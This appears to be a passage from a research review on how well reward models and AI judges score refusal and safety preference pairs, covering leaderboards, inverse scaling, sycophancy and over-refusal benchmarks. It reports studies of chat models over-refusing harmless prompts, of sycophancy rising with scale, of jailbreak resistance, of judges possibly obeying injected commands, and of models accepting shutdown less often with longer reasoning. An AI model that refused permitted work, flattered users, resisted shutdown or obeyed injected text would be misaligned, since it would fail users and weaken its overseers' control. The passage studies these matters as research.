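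As with model size, the difference may arise because a judge can work out a sum again but must get the convention for refusals from its training or instructions. ReasonGRM's instructions provide little help with this. They tell the judge to choose the assistant that "better follows the user's instructions and answers the question effectively", then list harmlessness among seven factors to consider. For a should-refuse pair, the first part of that instruction favours the harmful answer. The principles in Constitutional AI, by contrast, address harm directly. Chen and colleagues did not test different instructions, so it is unknown how much of the gap on safety comes from the wording.

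DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters, writes its own principles for each prompt and critiques the answers against them before scoring. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it scored 88.0% on RewardBench's safety pairs and 83.8% on mathematics and code. Skywork's score-only model, also built on Google's Gemma 2, scored 92.0% and 96.1%. On RMB, DeepSeek-GRM led instead, by 4.0 points on harmlessness pairs and 15.2 on helpfulness pairs. On both benchmarks, the models differed by 4 points on safety or harmlessness and by at least 12 on mathematics and code or helpfulness. Their training data differed, so writing principles is only one possible cause of these gaps.

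## Comparisons across published reward models

Leaderboards cover far more reward models than any controlled experiment, but the models differ in size, starting model, training data and method all at once. A leaderboard can therefore show whether models that judge facts or mathematics well also tend to judge refusals well, but not why. The link is weak on RewardBench 2, probably in large part because the models were trained on different data.

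### Leaders on safety and leaders overall

Malik and colleagues list 25 of the best models on RewardBench 2 as of mid-2025. Eight are AI judges and 17 are reward models that output a score. The table shows five of the 25.

| Model | Average of six domains | Safety | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.2% | 90.9% | 65.7% | 81.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3% | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.2% |
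| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 72.3% | 87.3% | 82.9% | 65.2% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 70.7% | 94.7% | 66.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (judge) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 60.8% | 72.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest average score but ranks eleventh on safety. QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 ranks seventeenth by average score but fourth on safety. GPT-4.1-mini, the cheaper version of GPT-4.1, scores 14.7 points lower than GPT-4.1 on safety (standard error 1.9) but 6.9 points higher on mathematics (standard error 3.4).

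The judges average 69.3% on mathematics and 86.8% on safety, compared with 64.5% and 91.2% for the reward models. Malik and colleagues note that the companies' content filters may have intercepted some of the safety requests before the judge could answer, so part of the judges' deficit on safety may not reflect their judgement.

Grouping the 17 reward models by size gives a rough picture of scaling.

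| Parameters | Models | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 10 | 70.3% | 61.7% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| 27 billion | 4 | 76.1% | 68.0% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| 70 billion | 3 | 78.7% | 69.2% | 84.9% | 90.6% |

Scores on factuality and mathematics rise with model size, while scores on safety and focus peak at middle sizes. This resembles the controlled comparisons between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but it is much weaker evidence. All four of the 27-billion models are closely related versions built on Google's Gemma 2, and two of the three 70-billion models are Malik and colleagues' own. The third, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores 96.4% on safety, so large models can do well on it. The list also includes only models with high averages, so a small model has to be unusually good to appear, which makes the effect of size look smaller than it is.

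Liu and colleagues, who trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, add newer entries from 2025. Two versions of LMUnit, a model that scores answers against written criteria, average 80.5% and 82.1%, well above Gemini 2.5 Flash. But their safety scores, 90.7% and 91.3%, are about the same as Gemini's. The best entry, an experimental Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averages 86.5% and scores 97.3% on safety.

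Its average is 4.4 points above the better LMUnit model's and 9.3 points above the highest on Malik and colleagues' list. It beats the best score on that list by only 0.4 points on safety, or two of the 450 items, and by 5.0 points on factuality (87.9% compared with 82.9%). In log-odds, these gains are 0.14 on safety and 0.40 on factuality, and the difference of 0.26 between them has an error of about 0.3. We can't tell from the top of the leaderboard whether progress on safety has slowed, because so few errors are left there.

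### Correlations between safety and the other domains

The table uses the full list to give the correlation of safety with each other domain, first for the 25 published models and then for the seven Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same 26 million pairs. A correlation of 1 means that the models' scores in the two domains lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that a high score in one domain doesn't help predict the score in the other.

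| Domain | 25 published models | Seven models, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Factuality | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ties | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Precise instructions | −0.01 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | −0.06 | 0.59 |

With 25 independent models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.2, so the only clear correlation in the first column is the one with focus. It does not depend on a single model, since it is still 0.75 without GPT-4.1-mini, by far the weakest model on safety.

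The contrast between the columns matters more than any single figure. The seven Skywork models differ mainly in size, and larger models do better at nearly everything. The 25 published models also differ in their training data, which can raise scores in one domain while lowering them in another. For example, training on Skywork's earlier collection of 80,000 pairs produced higher safety and focus scores but lower factuality scores than training on the Tülu collection. Across models trained on such different data, safety and factuality scores can be almost uncorrelated even if size improves both.

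Correlations are also weak between domains other than safety. Among the same 25 models, mathematics has a correlation of 0.25 with factuality and −0.06 with focus, and factuality has a correlation of 0.15 with focus. Since the helpfulness domains agree so little with one another, there is little reason to expect safety to follow them as a group. The six models compared earlier on RM-Bench show a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.05 between safety and mathematics.

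Across the seven Skywork models, safety and factuality have a correlation of 0.98, but safety rises by only 0.4 points for each additional point of factuality. Much of that difference in rates reflects the higher starting point on safety. The high correlation does not show that the two abilities improve at the same rate, because it would be the same if the slope were twice as steep.

Small test sets also weaken correlations. If a share $R$ of the variation between models in each domain is real and the rest is noise, then

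$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{safety}}\,R_{\text{other}}}$$

Given the number of items, $R$ for the published list is about 0.92 for safety and 0.69 for mathematics. A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore be measured as about 0.4, so this kind of noise explains little of the gap between 0.5 and −0.06.

A more serious problem is that the models are not independent. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues trained six of the 25 models on the RewardBench 2 list, all on the same two collections of data. If the 25 models provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the standard error of a correlation near zero is close to 0.4 instead of 0.2.

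Liu and colleagues also correlated the scores of 31 open reward models across several benchmarks. They found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently come with higher scores on the other benchmarks. These correlations cannot show which domain's gains fail to carry over, because a benchmark's overall score combines safety with other domains.

A Stanford lab has released item-by-item results for 188 models on RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. With that many models, the standard error of a correlation could fall to about 0.07, though it would be higher because some of the models are related. Researchers could also drop the safety items that nearly every model gets right, or group the models by base model before comparing them. Most usefully, they could test whether a single underlying ability explains results on both safety and factuality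 items, or whether the safety items require a separate one.

### A trade-off on RMB that depends on the selection

RMB appears to show a conflict between judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten leading models on each and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. They conclude that a reward model can hardly be good at both. They suggest that helpfulness labels favour detailed answers while harmlessness labels favour refusals, so a model that learns one style loses some accuracy on the other.

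The published scores show that this ranking used RMB's lists, where a model has to place the best answer above several others. Including all 19 models, or using accuracy on pairs instead of lists, changes the result a good deal.

| Score used for the ranking | The ten leading models | All 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −0.57 | +0.55 |
| Pairs | +0.35 | +0.69 |

The figure of +0.35 is doubtful. Two of the ten models have the same harmlessness accuracy on lists as on pairs, to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Without them, the correlation on pairs is −0.29. The figures for all 19 models depend much less on those two models.

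Choosing the leading models can itself turn a positive correlation into a negative one. A model weak on both kinds of judgement never reaches the top ten, while a model strong on one can get in despite being weak on the other. Suppose the two abilities follow normal curves with equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$. Keeping only the half of the models with the highest sum shrinks the variance of the sum to 36% of its former value and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged. The correlation among the remaining models is

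$$\rho_{\text{top half}} = \frac{0.36(1+\rho) - (1-\rho)}{0.36(1+\rho) + (1-\rho)}$$

Two unrelated abilities would therefore show a correlation of −0.47 in the top half, and a correlation of 0.55 would fall to about 0.1. Selection alone does not explain a drop from 0.55 to −0.57, but with ten models the 95% range for a correlation of −0.57 runs from about −0.9 to +0.1, so chance could account for the rest of the drop.

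The behaviour of AI judges may also contribute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of all on the helpfulness lists, at 70.5%, and the worst of the ten on the harmlessness lists, at 51.8%. Judges sometimes return neutral verdicts on harmful material, and a single neutral verdict can make a judge fail the whole list. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.1% of the harmlessness pairs right but only 29.9% of the lists. On harmlessness, the judges scored 22 points lower on lists than on pairs, compared with 16 points for reward models that output a score.

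Results from later models do not support a general trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu and colleagues published results on the same lists for 16 models, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.93. Eight of these models belong to their own series, in which size and data improve both scores together. Among the other eight, the correlation is 0.42, but with so few models this estimate is too uncertain to show much more than the absence of a strong trade-off.

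Zhou and colleagues found that leading reward models performed fairly consistently across helpfulness tasks but varied widely across kinds of harm. In scenarios involving sex, some scored above 70% and others below chance. All were weak on privacy and intellectual property. A single harmlessness score therefore depends heavily on how many prompts the benchmark contains for each kind of harm.

### Safety tests and general capability

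*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability to test whether they measure anything beyond it. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The study covers chat models and base language models, not reward models, so its results are only indirect evidence about agreement with preferences.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, such as the exam MMLU and the arithmetic test GSM8K. They rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and placed the results in a matrix $B$, with one row per model and one column per test. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If $PC_1$ holds those weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

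$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This number accounts for 71% of the variation between the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer, and correlated the two rankings. They did the same with estimated training compute, which they had for 21 of the models.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
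|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, by an AI judge | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' choices between two answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | Resisting prompts written by a language model | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| GCG | Resisting strings of text found by a search algorithm | −0.28 | −0.09 |

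The last three tests come closest to measuring refusal. They measure whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, can get it to assist with harmful behaviour. More capable models did somewhat worse on all three but much better at producing answers that people and AI judges prefer. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.4 as low.

With 26 models, the 95% range is about −0.6 to +0.1 for both human jailbreaks and GCG, so only the TAP result differs clearly from zero. The difference between the jailbreak tests and MT-Bench is much larger than this uncertainty. But eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so the true uncertainty is greater.

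The jailbreak score is the share of attacks that fail, so it combines a model's tendency to refuse, its ability to recognise a disguised request and its ability to carry one out. An attack on a very weak model may fail because the model writes nothing useful, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. A negative correlation with capability therefore does not necessarily mean that more capable models are less inclined to refuse.

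More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise what people consider wrong, but they are no better at resisting attacks. Choosing the better of two answers is also a matter of recognition, so a reward model's accuracy on refusal pairs might rise with capability. However, the model must also have learned when its labellers want a refusal, and general knowledge does not settle that. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge differ from tests of behaviour, but warn against relying on that difference without measurement.

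About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of this work, advises researchers to concentrate on safety problems that scale does not solve. The correlations apply to the models and training methods of early 2024. The paper itself recommends measuring them again whenever developers adopt new methods, since refusal training could strengthen or weaken the correlation between capability and resistance to attack.

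### Whether benchmark scores predict results

A safety score on a leaderboard is useful mainly if it predicts how a chat model will behave. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for picking the best of 16 answers, but their tests covered mathematics, code, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and general chat, not refusals. Scores in the factuality domain predicted these results best. Mathematics scores predicted results in mathematics and code well, while scores for focus and ties, which the tests barely cover, predicted less.

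Their experiments with reinforcement learning leave the same gap. One reward model scored 64.9% on safety and 49.8% on average, and the chat model trained with it averaged 60.2% across nine tasks. Another scored 86.4% on safety and 68.7% on average, and its chat model averaged 59.8%. The chat models' averages thus differed by only 0.4 points, although the reward models differed by more than 20 points on safety pairs. The two chat models may still refuse quite different requests, which an average over nine tasks cannot show.

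Zhou and colleagues had each of their score-only reward models pick the best of five answers on two helpfulness tests and on AdvBench, which measures whether a model resists harmful requests. They then compared the resulting rankings with those on RMB. The rankings correlated positively, and RMB's lists generally predicted the results better than its pairs. RewardBench predicted them poorly. This is some evidence that harmlessness scores carry over to behaviour, but the leaderboard has only eight reward models of this type, and AdvBench would not penalise a reward model that always picked a refusal.

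Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may also miss weaknesses that appear in use. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examine how a reward model's confidence changes when a prompt contains typing errors or an answer is formatted differently. For each pair, they calculate the Bradley-Terry probability of the chosen answer before and after the change. They measure the size of the fall by dividing its average by its standard deviation, then randomly reverse the signs of the individual changes many times to see how often chance alone would produce a fall as large.

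This can reveal a problem that preference agreement misses. If a typo in a harmful request lowers a reward model's confidence in the refusal from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change. But a slightly longer or more polished harmful answer might then reverse the ranking. Two reward models with equal safety scores could differ considerably in how easily such changes reverse their rankings.

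A fuller test of prediction would have reward models choose among a chat model's answers to both harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. The chat model would have to refuse some of the time on both kinds of prompt, because if it always refused a request, every reward model would pick a refusal, whatever its score on safety pairs. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak chat model to write their 16 answers for a similar reason: stronger models answered correctly so often that the reward models had little to choose between.

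## Studies of tasks on which larger models do worse

In the experiments with reward models, safety accuracy sometimes fell at larger sizes, though most of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. Outside safety, researchers have found tasks on which language models reliably get worse as they grow, a pattern they call inverse scaling. Their explanations lead to predictions about refusal pairs, and results on preference pairs can be used to test some of these predictions.

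### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for the task's importance, and plots of GPT-3's results at several sizes. The organisers then ran the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out tasks that exploited a quirk of one model family. They received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes, but no grand or second prize, because no entry showed convincingly that failing the task would do serious harm in practice.

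The extra models matter because anyone who selects questions by their results will find some on which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) lists 115 benchmark problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters average 66.1% and larger ones 41.5%. The researchers seem to have picked these problems because larger models did worse on them, so the gap does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

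The organisers also had contractors check a sample of each task's answers, and the contractors agreed with at least 98% of them. Wrong answers would have made the contest easy to win, because a more capable model will almost certainly score lower on simple questions if someone swaps "true" and "false" in the answers.

NeQA, one of the winning tasks, takes ordinary multiple-choice questions and inserts the word "not". Asked what a beagle is not a type of, the model must choose between a dog and a pigeon. Small models guess. Larger ones know that a beagle is a dog but overlook the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance. Suppose a model knows which animal goes with the beagle on a share $d$ of such questions, takes in the "not" on a share $n$ of those, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

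$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d) + dn = \tfrac{1}{2} + d\left(n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

More knowledge therefore lowers accuracy when the model misses the "not" more than half the time. A model with no knowledge scores 50%. With $d=0.6$ and $n=0.1$ the score is 26%, and with $d=0.95$ and $n=0.9$ it is 88%.

McKenzie and colleagues call this cause a distractor task: an easier task that resembles the real one. They propose three others:

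- **Strong prior:** the model prefers text it has memorised to the instructions in the prompt. Told to end a famous quotation with a different word, it gives the original.
- **Unwanted imitation:** the model reproduces errors or offensive material that are common in its training text.
- **Misleading examples:** the examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. In one task, every good bet in the examples wins and every bad bet loses, so the model learns to judge a bet by its outcome.

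They matched tasks to causes by reasoning about each task, so the causes are hypotheses.

### Scores that recover at larger sizes

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest PaLM was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each size, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives loss (lower is better). For the last column, the largest model was given one worked example and reasoned step by step.

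| Task and correct response | Cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction: repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Memo Trap: give a famous phrase a new ending | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Redefine: use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
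| Prompt Injection: copy a command without obeying it | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | – |
| Modus Tollens: accept a valid argument that people often reject | Unwanted imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a repeating pattern | Distractor | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| NeQA: answer a question containing "not" | Distractor | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
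| Sig Figs: round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 32.5 |
| Into the Unknown: choose new information over a known fact | Distractor | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after examples that repeat an answer | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |

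Wei, Kim and colleagues class six of the tasks as U-shaped, meaning that performance falls and then recovers as models grow. Four remain inverse, and one, Repetitive Algebra, improves throughout. They point out that a model can still perform poorly after a recovery. The largest PaLM beats the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled the largest model's accuracy on NeQA, Memo Trap and Into the Unknown, but lowered it on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra. Later models have solved several of the tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but scored below chance on Memo Trap. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all scored above 98% on Modus Tollens.

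McKenzie and colleagues expected performance to recover on tasks with distractors or misleading examples, because a capable enough model can do the real task. They found recovery harder to predict for the other two causes. PaLM's results fit this only loosely, since performance recovered on half of the distractor tasks and half of the strong-prior tasks.

A model of fixed size can also get worse as training continues. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training. On NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy fell over time at every model size. On Memo Trap and Redefine, small models tended to improve, while large ones improved at first and then declined. Tuning on human feedback doesn't necessarily help. On Resisting Correction, accuracy fell more steeply with size in models tuned this way.

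### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is right. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that it grew with size in Anthropic's models, up to 52 billion parameters, and that training on human feedback did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports those findings and extends them to PaLM. McKenzie and colleagues cite Perez's team as also finding that human feedback made models favour liberal answers to political questions, and that this bias was worse in larger models.

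Wei, Huang and colleagues tested PaLM on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer, after the user had given an opinion. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0% up to 540 billion. Tuning the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions raised it by 26.0%. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's view. If so, larger models do worse here because they are more capable, as in NeQA.

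They also tested the models on 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct. A short round of extra training on claims whose truth was unrelated to the user's opinion stopped this in the larger models. After that training, the 8-billion-parameter model began to accept every sum, probably because it could not already distinguish true claims from false ones.

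The trend with size can also reverse between generations of a product. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a sycophancy score of 1.94 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 1.71 (higher is worse). In the next generation, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53.

A sycophantic reward model would presumably favour compliance when a user presses for it, which would lower its accuracy on should-refuse pairs. This inference is by analogy, because these experiments tested chat models on questions of opinion and fact and did not compare refusals with compliant answers.

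### Longer reasoning

An AI judge can get worse by reasoning for too long, even if its size and training stay the same. Gema and colleagues asked models very easy questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant mathematics as distractors. They varied the amount of reasoning they requested, or took five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

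Distractors on unrelated subjects such as philosophy lowered scores by at most about two points. An alarming word in a harmless prompt is directly relevant to whether to refuse, so it is more like the inserted mathematics. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison by reasoning length on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer reasoning improved scores on two benchmarks and lowered them on the other two. With distractors chosen to be hard to dismiss, it lowered scores on all four for every model tested.

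The evidence on safety is much thinner. Gema and colleagues used 15 sets of questions about matters such as seeking power and accepting changes to one's goals. On questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers at first, but in only 47% as its reasoning lengthened. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for R1. They chose this set for closer study because its trends were clear, while most of the other results were flat or noisy. The models were also answering about themselves, which may have little to do with how they judge someone else's refusal.

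Longer reasoning mostly raised scores on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks or left them flat. Drops in score from larger model size therefore seem to have different causes than drops from longer reasoning, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's consistent errors from those that vary between attempts at the same task. Variation accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer, while the effect of model size differed between experiments. An AI judge that gets a pair wrong in four runs out of ten will usually get it right by majority vote, but repeating the judgment doesn't help if the judge is wrong every time.

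### The four causes applied to safety pairs

Each cause could take a recognisable form in a safety pair. The table gives the effect to expect as models grow.

| Cause | Possible form | Should-refuse accuracy | Should-respond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Reacting to an alarming word | Rises | Falls, then recovers |
| Unwanted imitation | Favouring harmful text because it is familiar | Falls | Little change |
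| Strong prior | Applying a learned refusal policy despite different instructions | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |
| Misleading examples | Learning from the training pairs that refusals win | Rises | Falls |

Liu and colleagues include a harmless question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The easy distractor task is to detect the word "kill", and the real task is to recognize that the killing is fictional. The formula for NeQA applies again, with $d$ as the share of prompts on which the model detects the alarming word and $n$ as the share of those on which it also recognizes that the word is harmless. On a harmful prompt, detecting the word is enough, so accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}d$.

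| Stage | $d$ | $n$ | Should-refuse | Should-respond | Discrimination | Lean towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices nothing | 0 | – | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Notices the word | 0.6 | 0.1 | 80% | 26% | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Reads the context | 0.95 | 0.9 | 97.5% | 88% | 3.1 | +0.4 |

The lean toward refusal grows first, and the ability to tell which prompts should be refused develops later. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat seems to be between the second and third stages, since it scores 80.5% on XSTest's should-refuse pairs and 41.6% on its should-respond pairs. Chat models that refuse too much also seem to react to surface signs of risk, according to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026).

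Results on preference pairs suggest that larger models are misled less often by alarming words, at least above 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on should-respond pairs rose between 7 and 72 billion parameters with all three of Wang and colleagues' training datasets, though with one of them the model had only become more inclined to prefer compliance. *CARMO* (2024) allows a rougher check with AI judges. On XSTest's should-respond pairs, GPT-4o got 95.2% right and GPT-4o-mini 95.6%, a difference of one pair. On the should-refuse pairs, GPT-4o got 96.8% right and GPT-4o-mini 89.6%. GPT-4o's discrimination is higher by 0.55 (standard error 0.22). OpenAI has not published the two models' sizes, but GPT-4o-mini is presumably much smaller.

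All of these models may be past the bottom of the U. The dip, if there is one, should appear in smaller reward models. The results for Skywork's models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters can't show it, because they come from RewardBench 2 and RMB, which have no should-respond pairs. Scoring these models on XSTest would test for the dip and take little compute.

Unwanted imitation would cause the opposite failure, with larger models preferring the harmful answer on pairs where they should refuse. This applies most directly when researchers rank answers by the probability the model assigns them, because larger language models are better at predicting text, including harmful text. A reward model that outputs a score learns from labels instead. DPO's implicit reward divides the trained model's probability by the reference model's, which should cancel much of what both models learned from the same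 text.

Wang and colleagues' results also count against this cause. They trained the same two Qwen models on each of three preference datasets, so anything the models had absorbed from harmful text should have lowered the larger one's should-refuse accuracy with all three. Accuracy was 7.0 points lower in the larger model with the RLHFlow data but differed by less than a point with the other two datasets, so the preference data are a likelier cause. For chat models, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found more unsafe answers from Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters than at 1 billion (14.5% against 6.2%), but the larger model often wrote a disclaimer before complying, which is not plain imitation of harmful text.

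The strong prior matters little for ordinary reward models, which receive no instructions. It could affect an AI judge instructed to apply an unusual refusal policy, if larger judges are more likely to apply the policy they learned in training instead. Larger judges might also be more likely to obey a command contained in the answer under review, as in Prompt Injection. Both predictions rest on analogy. Researchers could test the first by giving judges of several sizes the same unusual policy and counting how often each one follows it.

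Training data in which the refusal nearly always wins resembles misleading examples. The PKU-Alignment group's model of harm, which preferred the refusal on almost two thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts, may have learned from such data to prefer refusals in general, but it exists in only one size. Size seems to weaken at least one other shortcut, the preference for long answers. More training may instead strengthen shortcuts. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the loss on harmless prompts rose late in training on forum votes, although this does not show that accuracy fell.

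Most of the safety results at large sizes are better described as flat than as falling, and a flat score needs no such cause. Ceilings can produce one, and so can unreliable labels. If a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, and the model's errors are unrelated to the labellers', a model that picks the truly better answer with probability $a$ has a measured agreement of

$$w + (1-2w)\,a$$

People disagreed with 22% of GPT-4's choices in a sample of RMB's harmlessness pairs. If the people were always right, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 5.6 points. Random label errors could turn a gain into a fall only if they affected more than half of the pairs. The 7-point fall on should-refuse pairs with the RLHFlow data (standard error 1.7) therefore needs another explanation, such as a preference for compliance that the larger model learned more thoroughly from those data.

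## Studies of refusal in chat models

Researchers can also count refusals by sending harmful and harmless prompts to finished chat models. The results are only indirect evidence about preference agreement, because a reward model compares two existing answers, while a chat model has to write one. Whether a chat model refuses depends on the example answers it was trained on, its reward model, the length of its reinforcement learning and the instructions it receives. A company may also add a filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model. A chat model can therefore refuse a request even if its reward model would have scored an answer higher than the refusal.

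Instructions alone can change the refusal rate a great deal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of harmless prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. The wording of a prompt also affects refusal. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of close paraphrases, and found that models often refuse one version and answer another. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 59% of these prompts under a safety template, compared with 16.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench, which supplied some of the originals.

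### How the tests work

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("kill a Python process"), violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. They made small edits to these prompts to create 200 harmful ones ("kill a person"). Three of the researchers labelled the answers as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusal includes answers that first decline and then help anyway.

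| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Harmful prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, without | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 is ten times the size of Mistral 7B and refused more harmless prompts. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful prompts in Llama 2's safety training, so that those words alone came to trigger refusals. They could not check this because neither model's training data is public.

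Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write and check the 80,000 harmless prompts in *OR-Bench*. Mixtral 8x7B, a lightly restricted model, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound risky but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. If they rejected a prompt, Mistral 7B answered it, and the prompt was kept if the voters judged the answer safe. The benchmark also includes about 600 harmful prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless ones that at least three of six leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues counted refusals by matching stock phrases on the full set and by having GPT-4 judge the responses on the two smaller sets.

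Some of the "harmless" prompts are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that the voters pass 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, which they consider an upper limit, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Leading models refuse harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones, so these harmful prompts would tend to end up in the hard subset and could make up a sizeable part of it.

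*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a newer test, used one model to write prompts that sound harmful and another to judge whether they were. It kept only prompts that at least one of a pool of models refused, and people checked the 1,100 test prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the answers into refusals, full compliance and safe partial help. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the prompts, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself complied with fewer than half. Counting partial help separately matters because some newer policies prefer it to refusal. It made up 30 to 40% of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 models.

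### A strong trade-off in 2024 and almost none in 2026

Cui and colleagues tested 32 chat models and ranked them by how often they refused harmful prompts and by how often they refused the hard harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, so models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

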